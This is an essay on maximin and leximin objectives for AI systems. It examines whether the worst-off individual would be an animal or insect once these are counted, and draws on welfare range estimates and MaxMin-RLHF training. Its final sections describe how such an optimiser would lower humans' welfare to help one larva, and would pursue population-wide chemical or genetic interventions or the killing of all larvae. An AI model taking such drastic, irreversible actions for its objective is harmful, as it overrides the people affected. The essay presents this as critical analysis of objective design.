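# What happens to a maximin AI objective when animals and insects are counted

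## The maximin objective and why someone would give it to an AI

Maximin is a rule that ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off individual. It comes from welfare economics and political philosophy, where people use it to judge tax systems and institutions. In recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed it for systems whose decisions affect many people. An AI with a maximin objective picks the option that leaves the worst-off individual as well off as possible.

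Most authors who discuss the rule have humans in mind, but other animals can also fare badly, and there are far more of them. If wild animals, insects and other beings that may have feelings count as individuals, the worst-off individual is probably not human, and the AI would work to relieve that creature's suffering. Some people take this as proof that the objective is absurd, while others think concern for the worst-off always implied it. The dispute depends partly on details of the rule that are easy to overlook.

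### The rule and its tie-break

To write the objective down, a designer first needs a set of individuals whose welfare counts. Call this set the list, or S. For each individual i on the list, u_i(x) is i's welfare level in outcome x: how well or badly i fares, on a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers mean net suffering. The maximin objective is then

W(x) = min over i in S of u_i(x)

and the AI chooses the available outcome with the highest W.

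*Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne 2006) gives two distributions that show how maximin differs from utilitarianism. In the first outcome, three individuals have welfare levels of 2, 3 and 4. In the second, they have 1, 99 and 99. Utilitarianism adds up welfare, so it ranks the second outcome higher, by 199 to 9. Maximin compares only the lowest levels, so it ranks the first outcome higher, by 2 to 1, even though the second and third individuals would have 191 more units between them in the second outcome.

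Maximin also leaves many outcomes tied. Levels of 2, 4 and 9 get the same score as levels of 2, 3 and 3, although the first outcome is better for two individuals and worse for nobody. Leximin adds a tie-breaking rule to maximin. If the worst-off are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on until the levels differ, so it ranks 2, 4, 9 above 2, 3, 3. The comparison goes by position, so the second worst-off may be a different individual in each outcome. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) classifies plain maximin as a dictatorship of a position, because the worst-off position alone determines the ranking, whoever occupies it.

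The tie-break matters when the AI can't help the worst-off individual. Suppose that individual stays at −50 whatever the AI does. Every option then scores −50, so maximin ranks curing everyone else's illnesses no higher than doing nothing. Under leximin, the comparison moves to the next-worst-off individual, and the cure ranks higher. However, tiny changes can reverse a leximin ranking. If the worst-off individual in the 2, 4, 9 outcome drops to 1.999, that outcome goes from better than 2, 3, 3 to worse. Still, a designer who asks for maximin almost certainly wants leximin.

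### Why people favour it

The simplest reason to give an AI a maximin objective is to avoid sacrificing people for a larger total. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) begins from the conviction that justice does not let the advantages of many outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. Maximizing the total permits that trade if enough people gain, and the thought of a very capable AI making such trades at scale is unpleasant. Maximin forbids trades that lower the welfare level of the worst-off individual, but it doesn't protect those who are better off in the same way. Under maximin, the individuals who could have had 99 end up with 3 and 4 so that somebody else can have 2 instead of 1.

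A second argument comes from Rawls's thought experiment about which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would occupy. Because they might end up in the worst place, they have a motive to make it bearable. Rawls illustrates the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty with three decisions whose payoffs depend on unknown circumstances. In hundreds of dollars, the first pays −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin picks the third because its worst payoff is better than the worst payoff of either other decision. Someone nearly sure of the last circumstance would do better with the second, which would then pay 14, and Rawls grants that maximin is generally a poor guide. He thinks it becomes plausible when the chooser has no usable probabilities, cares little about gains above the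 guaranteed minimum, and could hardly live with the worst results of the alternatives.

How much this argument supports is doubtful. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that the rule for choosing under uncertainty and the principle of fair distribution are "two very different things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later held that the choice rule cannot justify the principle by itself. The third condition fails when the alternative is a society that guarantees everyone basic liberties and a decent minimum, and above that maximises average welfare, because nobody at the bottom of that society faces anything intolerable. His main argument then became reciprocity, the idea that among people who cooperate, the better-off should never gain at the expense of the worse-off.

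The economist John Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to maximise the overall return instead. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies of this question, with 2,508 participants playing a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four players with unequal fields and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could help the players who started out most disadvantaged, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning their own position, and others already knew it. In the first study, the odds of choosing the principle for the disadvantaged were about nine times higher behind the veil, and in the next three they were two to four and a half times higher. Risk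 aversion seems to explain little of this. In the first study, references to fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about half the variation in their choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for under 7 percent.

In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect of the veil, so the wording of the descriptions may partly explain the effect found in other studies. Choosing between two principles in a four-player game is also very different from endorsing absolute priority for the worst-off, however much everyone else loses.

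Some people also defend maximin as a very egalitarian compromise between equality and efficiency, but this defence looks weak. Maximin ranks levels of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 90 above levels of 1, 30, 30, 30 and 30, even though the second outcome has the larger sum and, on the usual measures, the more equal spread. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, argues that the problem is general, because every existing proof of maximin from premises about equality and efficiency becomes an impossibility result once the notion of equality meets a formal condition that any reasonable notion must meet. Defenders have to rely on other grounds, such as the refusal to sacrifice.

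### The difference principle is narrower

Rawls's difference principle is much more limited than W(x), although people often call maximin "Rawlsian". It requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. It applies to the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls measures advantage by people's long-term prospects of "primary goods" such as income, wealth and opportunities, and expressly declines to ask how much satisfaction people get from them. W(x) depends on the welfare of a single individual, whereas Rawls's least advantaged are a group. He suggests counting everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker, or less, or else everyone with less than half the median.

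Whether it would help to give an AI the group version depends on where the boundary of the group lies. Tungodden and Vallentyne study principles that give absolute priority to a least advantaged group. They prove that if the group is everyone below the average, and the rankings never run in a circle, no such principle can rank an outcome above another whose worst-off individual is better off. The proof depends on the average always leaving out the best-off individual and, if the best-off gain enough, rising far enough to include everyone else. Trade-offs within the group are possible if the boundary is instead calculated from the worst-off individual's level, or if it is a fixed number, which the designer would have to defend. For example, if the boundary is 10 and the AI adds up everyone's welfare but ignores anything above 10, levels of 1, 10 and 10 beat levels of 2, 9 and 9.

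Rawls also saw how lopsided this priority can look. If only the worst-off matter, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars can depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that real societies do not face such choices, because where people have equal liberties, open positions and a competitive economy, large gains at the top tend to come with gains lower down, and great disparities do not last. That may be true of human institutions, but it gives no assurance to a designer who writes W(x) into an AI and applies it to every outcome the AI can bring about.

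### Maximin in AI systems that serve many people

AI researchers have mostly taken up the simpler version. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggested that people behind a veil of ignorance might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which for a global technology means the world's worst-off people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, present the maximin and utilitarian formulas as two ways to score an AI system's effects on society. By late 2026, maximin is one of several familiar options in the field. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with equal weighting, consensus and random selection as ways to combine conflicting preferences, and treats the choice among them as a question of values. Some researchers have built maximin into training methods for language models, the systems behind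 chatbots.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's welfare by how much better a model's choices suit that person than coin flips would. A designer can use maximin to set a welfare floor at the highest level that some model could guarantee to everyone, then maximise total welfare among the models that meet it. This breaks maximin's ties by total welfare, whereas leximin would compare the second worst-off. The researchers tried floors of several heights on data from 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Without a floor, both the utilitarian optimum and the standard method of training on human ratings left some people worse off than coin flips. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. The drop came from a small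 number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else worse off, so even among ordinary chatbot users, a few people near the bottom can affect what everyone gets.

### What the rule presupposes

An AI can follow maximin only if it can tell who is worst off, which is a modest requirement in theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that maximin requires level comparisons, of the form "this individual fares at least as well here as that one fares there". Stretching or compressing the welfare scale in the same way for everyone doesn't change how maximin ranks outcomes. A utilitarian sum requires comparisons of gains and losses, such as whether one individual gains twice as much as another loses. Maximin doesn't need these, so the designer need not know how much worse off the worst-off individual is. But the designer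 has to identify that individual correctly, because a mistake there changes the whole objective.

Maximin on a fixed list of individuals does not need a zero point. If you add 100 to every welfare level, the same individual is still worst off. The definition of a welfare level includes a zero for other questions, such as whether a life holds more suffering than happiness, or whether it is better for a being to exist than not.

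The fixed list is a more serious assumption. Tungodden and Vallentyne adopt it explicitly because, they say, cases where a choice affects who exists are much more complex. With maximin, for example, if the designer takes the minimum over whoever exists in each outcome, W can rise because the worst-off individual has ceased to exist, even though nobody is better off.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons of welfare levels are harder to justify if welfare consists in felt experience, which each individual knows only from the inside, than if it consists in something more objective. Using primary goods avoids much of this difficulty for people, since an outsider can look up a person's income. It doesn't help with a sparrow, which has no income or career prospects. If anything matters to a sparrow, it is presumably how its life feels.

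So the natural condition for a place on the list is sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. If welfare is a matter of experience, a being without sentience has no welfare level to compare. Sentient beings may also differ in their welfare range, the distance between the worst and the best welfare an individual of a given kind can have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse's welfare can run from −10 to 10 and a human's from −100 to 100, giving ranges of 20 and 200. A mouse could then never be as badly off as a human in agony, but it could be if its welfare could also run from −100 to 100.

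Blackorby and Bossert note in their survey that sentient animals have experiences and that a social ranking could take account of their interests. They then consider only human beings, but this restriction doesn't change their formulas, because nothing in them depends on species. This raises the question of who is worst off when animals are also counted.

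## Finding the worst-off individual across species

Adding animals to the list can never raise the maximin score. If S holds the humans and T holds the animals, the lowest welfare level on the combined list is the lower of the two separate minimums:

min over S and T = min(min over S, min over T) ≤ min over S

A maximin objective scores an outcome by its worst-off individual, so counting more individuals can lower the score but never raise it. Adding a billion contented animals leaves the score unchanged. If even one animal fares worse than every human, the score depends only on the worst-off animal.

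In an invented example, human A is thriving at +80, human B has a painful illness and is at −40, a contented mouse is at +5, and a dying insect larva is at −60. Human welfare can range from −100 to 100, the mouse's from −10 to 10, and the larva's from −60 to 60. The larva has only a 0.3 probability of being sentient, but the example assumes for now that it is. With only the two humans counted, W is −40 and the AI helps human B. Adding the mouse changes nothing, even though the mouse is far worse off than human A. Adding the larva lowers W to −60, and the AI helps the larva instead of human B.

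Whether the real world looks like this depends on how many animals there are, how their lives go and, most of all, how low their welfare can fall.

### The argument from numbers

Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. That is roughly 2.4 million ants for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose that every welfare level, human or ant, is a random draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Every individual then has the same chance of drawing the lowest level, so the chance that the worst-off individual is human is

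N_h / (N_h + N_a)

where N_h is the number of humans and N_a the number of animals. With ants as the only animals, this is about 1 in 2.4 million.

Ants are a small fraction of all individual animals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) gives rough figures of 10^18 land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives), 10^20 marine arthropods and 10^21 nematodes, which are tiny worms. If nematodes are counted, the chance that the worst-off individual is human drops to about 1 in 120 billion.

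The formula assumes that every individual's welfare is drawn from the same distribution, which nobody has a reason to believe. The result therefore depends only on how many individuals there are of each kind. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (Grilo, 2025) uses a figure of 10^30 bacteria. With that figure, the worst-off individual is a bacterium, with near certainty. Most people would reject this result, since bacteria probably have no experiences.

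A better version compares the chances of faring extremely badly. Suppose that at every very low welfare level, an ant is c times as likely as a human to be below it. The chance that the worst-off individual is human is then approximately

N_h / (N_h + c × N_a)

If an ant is a thousand times less likely than a human to fall that low, the chance that the worst-off individual is human is still only about 1 in 2,400, because there are so many ants. If an ant is a million times less likely, the chance rises to 29 percent. If ants cannot fall that low at all, the worst-off individual is certainly human, however many ants there are.

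### How most wild animals live and die

There is reason to think that many of the animals that can suffer badly do. Many fish, frogs and insects produce hundreds or thousands of eggs, but in a stable population each breeding pair leaves on average only two offspring that live to breed. If a female lays 1,000 eggs in her life, about 998 of them fail to develop or become animals that die before reproducing. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that suffering must therefore outweigh happiness in nature. Most animals starve, freeze or are killed by predators or parasites soon after they come into existence, with hardly any time for anything good to happen to them. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics holds, in *Egalitarianism* (2023), that nonhuman animals are generally worse off than humans.

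In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in total. He modelled both as incentives that evolved because they led animals to survive and reproduce. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in that model. The corrected version does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment is greater, and it shows that a higher rate of failure to reproduce can make average welfare better or worse, depending on the species. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argue that wild animals' lives may often be much better than this literature assumes. They add that without ways to measure welfare in the wild, both sides rely mostly on intuition.

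Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a maximin objective, however. Horta, Ng and their critics disagree about total and average welfare, but W(x) depends only on the worst-off individual, and nobody in the debate denies that some wild animals die horribly. If 999 of every 1,000 young fish lived pleasantly and died without noticing, but a parasite slowly ate the last one alive, the minimum would still be as low as ever despite the very high average.

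A more relevant objection, and surely a correct one, is that many of the 998 die as eggs or embryos, before they could feel anything, so counts of early deaths overstate the number of painful ones. But excluding 999 of every 1,000 ants only raises the chance that the worst-off individual is human from 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 2,400. Corrections of this size can't justify the human-centred reading of maximin; only a limit on how badly animals can fare would.

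### Whether humans can fall lower than animals

Philosophers have argued for such a limit in a debate about mice. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan observes that people normally fare far better than animals, because human lives contain goods that animals lack. If animals count equally and the worse-off have a special claim on us, then it seems we should shift resources from people to mice, snakes and perhaps flies, for instance by leaving expensive cheese out for the mice. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that animals count for less than people.

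Kagan compares typical welfare levels, but the comparison may be quite different for the worst-off individuals, since a mouse with a narrow welfare range is never far below neutral. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, argues that if our mental capacities greatly increase our ability to flourish, they presumably also greatly increase our ability to suffer, so the worst-off humans are worse off than the worst-off animals. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, more cautiously suggest that mice and rattlesnakes might be unable to suffer as much as we can, because humans remember past suffering and anticipate future suffering much more.

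Both papers give a second reply to Kagan, but it doesn't work under maximin. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine spending $10 on either a malaria net for a person or a fancy cheese for a mouse. The person gains so much more that helping the person can be right even if the mouse is worse off. But this assumes that a large gain to the better-off can outweigh a small gain to the worse-off. Crummett says the reply fails if distribution has absolute priority over total welfare, as it does under maximin. So the case that the worst-off individual is a human depends entirely on how low each kind of being's welfare can fall.

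The floor for a kind of being is the lowest welfare level it can reach. Suppose the human floor is −H and the floor for some kind of animal is −rH, where r is the animal floor as a fraction of the human floor. Then any human whose welfare is below −rH is worse off than every animal of that kind, no matter how many of those animals exist or how they die.

In the example, H is 100. The mouse has an r of 0.1, so human B at −40 is worse off than any mouse could be. The larva has an r of 0.6, so it can be worse off than human B, but a human at −61 would be worse off than every such larva. If the larva instead cannot fall below −7, and the dying larva is at that floor, the levels are 80, −40, 5 and −7. W is then −40, and the AI goes back to helping human B. It would still help human B if there were twenty quadrillion more larvae, all dying at −7.

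When many species are counted, the one with the largest r sets the threshold. If the largest r is 0.9, a single person faring below −90 is enough to make the worst-off individual human. Somebody probably does fare that badly, because with 8.2 billion people alive, some are at any moment burning, being tortured or dying in untreated pain, and at least one is likely to be close to the human floor. The objection therefore succeeds if every animal's floor is noticeably higher than ours, but fails if a single populous species has a floor as low as ours or lower, because the same argument from numbers then applies to that species.

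Some evidence supports the idea that richer minds suffer more. *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes several possible mechanisms. Emotions such as depression or love may add to physical pain. Some researchers think that highly social animals evolved stronger pains because visible distress brings help, which would lower the worst level of welfare a human can experience. Predators pick out injured prey, so prey animals may instead have evolved to hide their pain or to feel less of it.

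It isn't obvious, though, that cleverer animals feel worse pain. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on comparing animals, contrasts two hypotheses. On the expansion hypothesis, cognitive sophistication widens the range of possible pain. On the compression hypothesis, it only adds finer gradations within a fixed range, so one animal might distinguish 99 grades of pain below the worst and another only 3, while the worst is equally bad for both. Fischer also points out that a human can reason about avoiding future harm. A chicken presumably can't, so it may need a stronger pain to learn the same thing. Excruciating pain also overwhelms other thinking, so it may be the state in which we most resemble other animals.

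The argument that memory and anticipation make human suffering worse is weaker for extreme pain. Dread can make a human's week much worse than a mouse's, but someone in overwhelming pain may have no attention left for the past or the future. Foresight can also help, because a patient who knows that the pain will stop in an hour has a comfort that an injured mouse lacks.

Some activists think an insect's worst sensation must be no more than a faint feeling. Rethink Priorities doubts this, because a feeling that faint would do little to make an insect flee or feed. The writer Brian Tomasik has explored the opposite idea, that a few firing pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. There is little evidence for that either, and an animal whose every experience was extreme would probably make poor decisions.

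Other mammals are the strongest candidates for the worst-off individual. Their emotional systems resemble ours in brain and behaviour, and Rethink Priorities considers it more likely that their range of intensity is roughly similar to ours than that ours is much wider. But rough similarity doesn't settle a maximin comparison. If the worst a rat can feel is 95 percent as bad as the worst a human can feel, a human in the last 5 percent of the human range is still worse off than any rat, but if it is 105 percent as bad, a rat could be worse off than any human.

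Unusual individuals further complicate the search for the worst-off. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* restricts an animal's capacity for welfare to the normal variation of its species, which is sensible for a charity choosing between pigs and chickens. But maximin depends on the single worst-off individual, who may be outside that normal variation. People differ widely in how much the same mild stimulus hurts them, and if rats do too, the welfare of the most sensitive rat may fall far below what is normal for rats. The same is true of the most sensitive human, but there may be more rats than people, and so more chances for an extreme case.

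### Estimates of welfare ranges

Nobody has measured r directly. Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, notes that animal welfare science has methods for assessing individual animals but no established method for comparing results between individuals. The best-known numbers come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which compares the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species with the human range. The estimates assume that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

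There is no agreed way to measure how intense an animal's experiences are, so the researchers reviewed the literature on more than 90 traits that might indicate it, all connected with learning, decision-making or emotion. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how they turned the results into numbers. A judgement that a species "likely" has a trait became a probability between 0.75 and 1, and weaker judgements became lower probabilities. Traits nobody had studied counted as absent. A computer then drew the presence or absence of each trait 10,000 times, added up the traits, and divided the animal's score by the score of a human with all of them. Eight models did this in different ways, for example by cubing the sum or by using only the most trusted traits. A ninth divided the animal's number of neurons by the human number. Each model received equal weight.

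The researchers also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than we do, and they multiplied each result by the probability that the animal is sentient. In the table below, the human range is 1. The last column gives means from the project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, as reported by Grilo. A dash means Grilo gives no figure for that species.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean in the later book |
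|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | – |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | – |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 | – |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 | – |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.073 |
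| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | – |

The book supersedes the older figures. Fischer wrote in a 2025 reply to Grilo that Rethink Priorities now endorses only what it published in the book. The figures for the smaller animals rose substantially, to more than five times the old median for black soldier flies and almost nine times for shrimp. The shrimp figure is uncertain because Grilo gives it as 0.08 in a discussion under *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025). The book has no estimate for larvae. The team had included silkworms in the first round mainly to see what results the model would give for them.

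These numbers already include the probability of sentience, so they can't be read as values of r. If an animal is sentient, our doubt about its sentience doesn't raise its floor. Duffy puts the median probability of sentience for black soldier flies at 0.218. Dividing the old median range of 0.013 by this gives about 0.06. The correction is crude, because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of the ratio, but it suggests that a sentient fly has about 6 percent of our range. On the scale of the example, a symmetrical range of that size would put the fly's floor at −6. The central estimate is therefore close to the larva that stops at −7 and far from the one that can reach −60.

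Even a correct estimate of a species' welfare range doesn't show how low its welfare can fall. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and chicken welfare from −9 to 1. The chicken's range is a tenth of the human's, but only the chicken can suffer. For simplicity, Rethink Priorities assumes that the human range is symmetrical around neutral, and it defines the top as the average welfare of an average person in full health. The bottom is then only as far below neutral as that average is above it. Agony may be far worse than that, for humans and for animals. This may hardly matter to a charity comparing cage systems, but a maximin objective depends on the extreme low end of the scale, which the definition leaves out.

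Critics also think that the method favours small animals. *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* objects that the project largely disregarded neuron counts and that its scoring system made tiny values very unlikely. Grilo gives an example from one of the nine models, which weights 37 traits equally. In that model, a 12.5 percent chance of having a single trait gives even the simplest organism at least 0.3 percent of the human range, before any discount for doubtful sentience. Grilo prefers to take the geometric mean of the project's values and neuron counts, which lowers pigs from 0.515 to about 0.05 and bees from 0.071 to less than 0.001. Fischer answered that the method was never meant for organisms that are very unlikely to be sentient, and that the orders of magnitude deserve more trust than the precise numbers.

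Even the orders of magnitude are in dispute. According to Anima International, an animal advocacy group that works on getting AI systems to value animal welfare, Grilo estimates that the human welfare range is between one and about 100,000 times that of a chicken. At the low end, a suffering chicken can be as badly off as a suffering human, while at the high end even the worst imaginable chicken life is only slightly bad by comparison.

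The central estimates support Brouwer, van der Deijl and Crummett. Neither the median nor the revised mean reaches the human range for any of the 11 species, so if floors are proportional to ranges, the worst-off individual is probably human. But maximin depends on the species with the lowest floor, and the more species we are uncertain about, the more likely it is that at least one has a low floor. For pigs, octopuses and shrimp, the 95th percentile is above 1, so the model gives each of them at least a 5 percent chance of a wider range than ours. Wild mammals and fish include thousands of species that nobody has assessed. The chance that at least one species has a wider range than ours is clearly greater than the chance for any single species, although these chances aren't independent, since a flaw in the method would affect all of them.

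"Almost surely nonhuman" is therefore too strong. The formula that produces 1 in 2.4 million leaves out the most important factor, which is how intensely each species can suffer. The evidence on this is weak, and it points mildly against the worst-off individual being an insect. "Quite possibly nonhuman" is safe, and "probably nonhuman" is defensible for someone who thinks other mammals can suffer as intensely as we do. A designer can't rule out either a human or a nonhuman, and the two lead to very different objectives.

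### Moments, lifetimes and missing goods

The welfare levels so far describe how individuals fare at a particular moment. A designer could also score whole lives. Rethink Priorities points out that an animal with a lower capacity for welfare at any one time may still accumulate more of it by living longer. A short life lowers the total, so an animal with half the human range that lives ten years has one sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives 80 years.

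Suppose that human A spends 80 years at +80, human B spends 50 years at −40, the mouse lives for two years at +5, and the larva lives for three days at −60. Multiplying levels by years gives lifetime totals of 6,400 for human A, −2,000 for human B, 10 for the mouse and about −0.5 for the larva. Human B is now by far the worst off. The larva suffered more intensely than human B ever did, but for only three days. On this measure, a human is worse off than the larva if the suffering in their life outweighs the good by more than the equivalent of four and a half days at −40.

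Short-lived animals therefore rarely rank last by lifetime total, however many of them there are. The worst-off individual is usually a person with decades of misery, or an animal that lives long enough to accumulate it. A sow kept in a crate for four years at −50 would score −200, which is 400 times worse than the larva. A lifetime total can also hide suffering. If human B had spent one year at −40 and the other 49 at +30, the total would be 1,430, and the larva would be the worst-off of the four. An AI with this objective would then ignore human B's terrible year.

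Objective list theories of welfare count more than feelings. On these theories, a life goes well if it contains goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. If missing these goods makes an individual badly off, the contented mouse becomes a serious candidate for the worst off. It isn't in pain, but it will die within two years without having known or achieved much, whereas human B may have friends, children and a life's work. This comparison, which troubled Kagan, would put many animals near the bottom simply because of their species, even if they weren't suffering.

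Crummett uses fantasy fiction to test whether such a gap is a misfortune that calls for redress. Elves have roughly human minds but live many times longer, so any human misses centuries of good life that an elf enjoys. Yet readers don't usually feel that the elves owe humans compensation. Crummett attributes this to people caring less about inequalities that come from nature than about those that come from other people's actions, an attitude some political philosophers defend. W(x), however, has no term for the cause of low welfare, so if missing goods count, a being that lacks them by nature is as badly off as one that somebody robbed of them.

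A designer could also measure each being against its own capacities, and then the larva at its floor of −60 would be as badly off as a human at −100. Of all these measures, intensity at a moment is most closely connected to sentience, the condition for being on the list. If the designer applies it to every moment of every life, the AI has to find the worst moment that anyone on the list will experience, which may well be a wild animal's.

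## What an optimiser does when the worst-off individual is a wild animal

Suppose the designer has put animals on the list, and the worst-off individual is the dying larva from the earlier example, at −60. Human B is at −40, the mouse at 5 and human A at 80. The AI can give only one treatment, either easing the larva's condition to −59 or curing human B, who would rise to 0. Treating the larva gives W = −59, while curing human B leaves W at −60. A maximin AI therefore treats the larva, although human B would have gained forty times as much.

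The AI would decide the same way if there were eight billion people at −40 instead of one. As long as the larva is alone at the bottom, giving it an extra unit of welfare raises W by 1, while giving that unit to anyone else leaves W unchanged. This is worst-off domination, in which one individual, or one kind of individual, at the bottom determines everything the objective recommends.

Helping other individuals matters only once the larva's welfare has risen to their level. At −40, the AI has to raise the larva and human B together, and at 5 it has to raise the mouse too. A mouse's welfare cannot go above 10, so with even one such mouse on the list, W cannot either, and raising human welfare from 10 to 100 has no value under plain maximin.

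This objective also gives no weight to harms to better-off individuals, provided they stay above the worst-off. If the AI could raise the larva from −60 to −59 only by lowering human A from 80 to −58, it would do so, even though human A would lose 138 units and the larva would gain one. Leximin gives the same answer because the lowest levels in the two outcomes already differ.

### Maximin as a training algorithm

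Researchers already train language models with a rule of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower limit on how badly a single reward model must serve a group of users. The limit rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences get more unusual. They proposed learning a separate reward model for each group and then choosing the policy π, the model's way of answering, that maximises

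min over groups u of F_u(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to the answers. The second term penalises departures from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In each round of training, the algorithm computes F_u for every group, then adjusts the language model towards the reward of the group with the lowest value alone. In one experiment, 80 percent of the simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 percent wanted them to be short. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short.

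A larger experiment used GPT-4 to play the users and to judge the answers. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, answers from standard training beat the original model's answers 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. With maximin, both figures were higher, at 57.5 and 60 percent.

Maximin works well here because the groups want compatible things and neither is hard to satisfy. If an update leaves the other group worst off, the next update serves that group instead. If we added a group of larvae whose reward was far below everyone else's and barely responded to anything the model did, the algorithm's first step would select the larvae every time, so every adjustment would follow their reward. The algorithm would still compute the human groups' rewards, but it would use them only to check which group was worst off.

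*MPO* (2025) describes the same rule in terms of weights. The maximin objective is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as low as possible. Because the larvae's reward is far below everyone else's, they get all the weight and humans get none.

More recent work has kept the maximin rule or softened it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) keep it in *SharedRep-RLHF* and describe MaxMin-RLHF as the de facto framework for fairness between groups. They repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups about equally well only once the minority's share reached about 20 percent. Below that, the minority supplied too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model. Their method learns the traits that all groups share from everyone's data, and only the differences from each group's own data.

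Wild insects are in a much worse position than any human minority, because they supply no preference comparisons. Somebody would have to write their reward function and put it on the same scale as the human ones. Human data would help only to the extent that insects and people want the same things. Any mistake in the larvae's reward function would misdirect all of training, because it is the only one the algorithm optimises.

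Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, soften the rule. They object that training on the minimum throws away the rewards of every group but one and can stall once the worst-served group has improved. Their method gives every group some weight, with more for groups that have scored badly so far. On survey questions, it improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28 percent compared with plain averaging, and in most tests it kept overall results higher than the minimum rule did. It builds on an older formula for combining the rewards r_i of N groups:

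(1/a) × log of the average of exp(a × r_i)

The result approaches the minimum as a goes towards minus infinity, and the maximum as a becomes large and positive. At a = 0, the rule is defined as the ordinary average. With the four welfare levels of the example and a = −0.1, curing human B scores −46.2 and easing the larva's condition scores −46.5, so the AI cures human B. At a = −1, it eases the larva's condition instead. A modest softening of the minimum can therefore reverse the choice, but a rule close enough to the minimum still favours the larva.

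### A million larvae at the bottom

Now suppose that a million larvae are at −60, the lowest welfare they can have. Any number of larvae can be at this minimum together, so an exact tie is plausible here, even though two welfare levels will rarely match otherwise.

When only one larva was at the bottom, plain maximin put it ahead of all humanity. With a million larvae at −60, treating one leaves 999,999 there and W unchanged, so the AI no longer has any reason to treat just one. Changes in human welfare don't affect W either, as long as nobody falls below −60. W is −60 whether the AI cures human B, leaves human B ill or pushes human A down to −59.

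The AI stops being indifferent if it can reach all the larvae at once. Raising each of them by one unit takes a million units of welfare and lifts W to −59. Using the same million units to raise roughly 16,700 larvae to neutral leaves W at −60, as does helping all but one of the larvae. A capable AI would therefore look for measures that reach every animal at the bottom, such as a chemical in the water or a genetic change that spreads through the population. If the designer takes the minimum over whoever exists in each outcome, killing all the larvae would also raise W.

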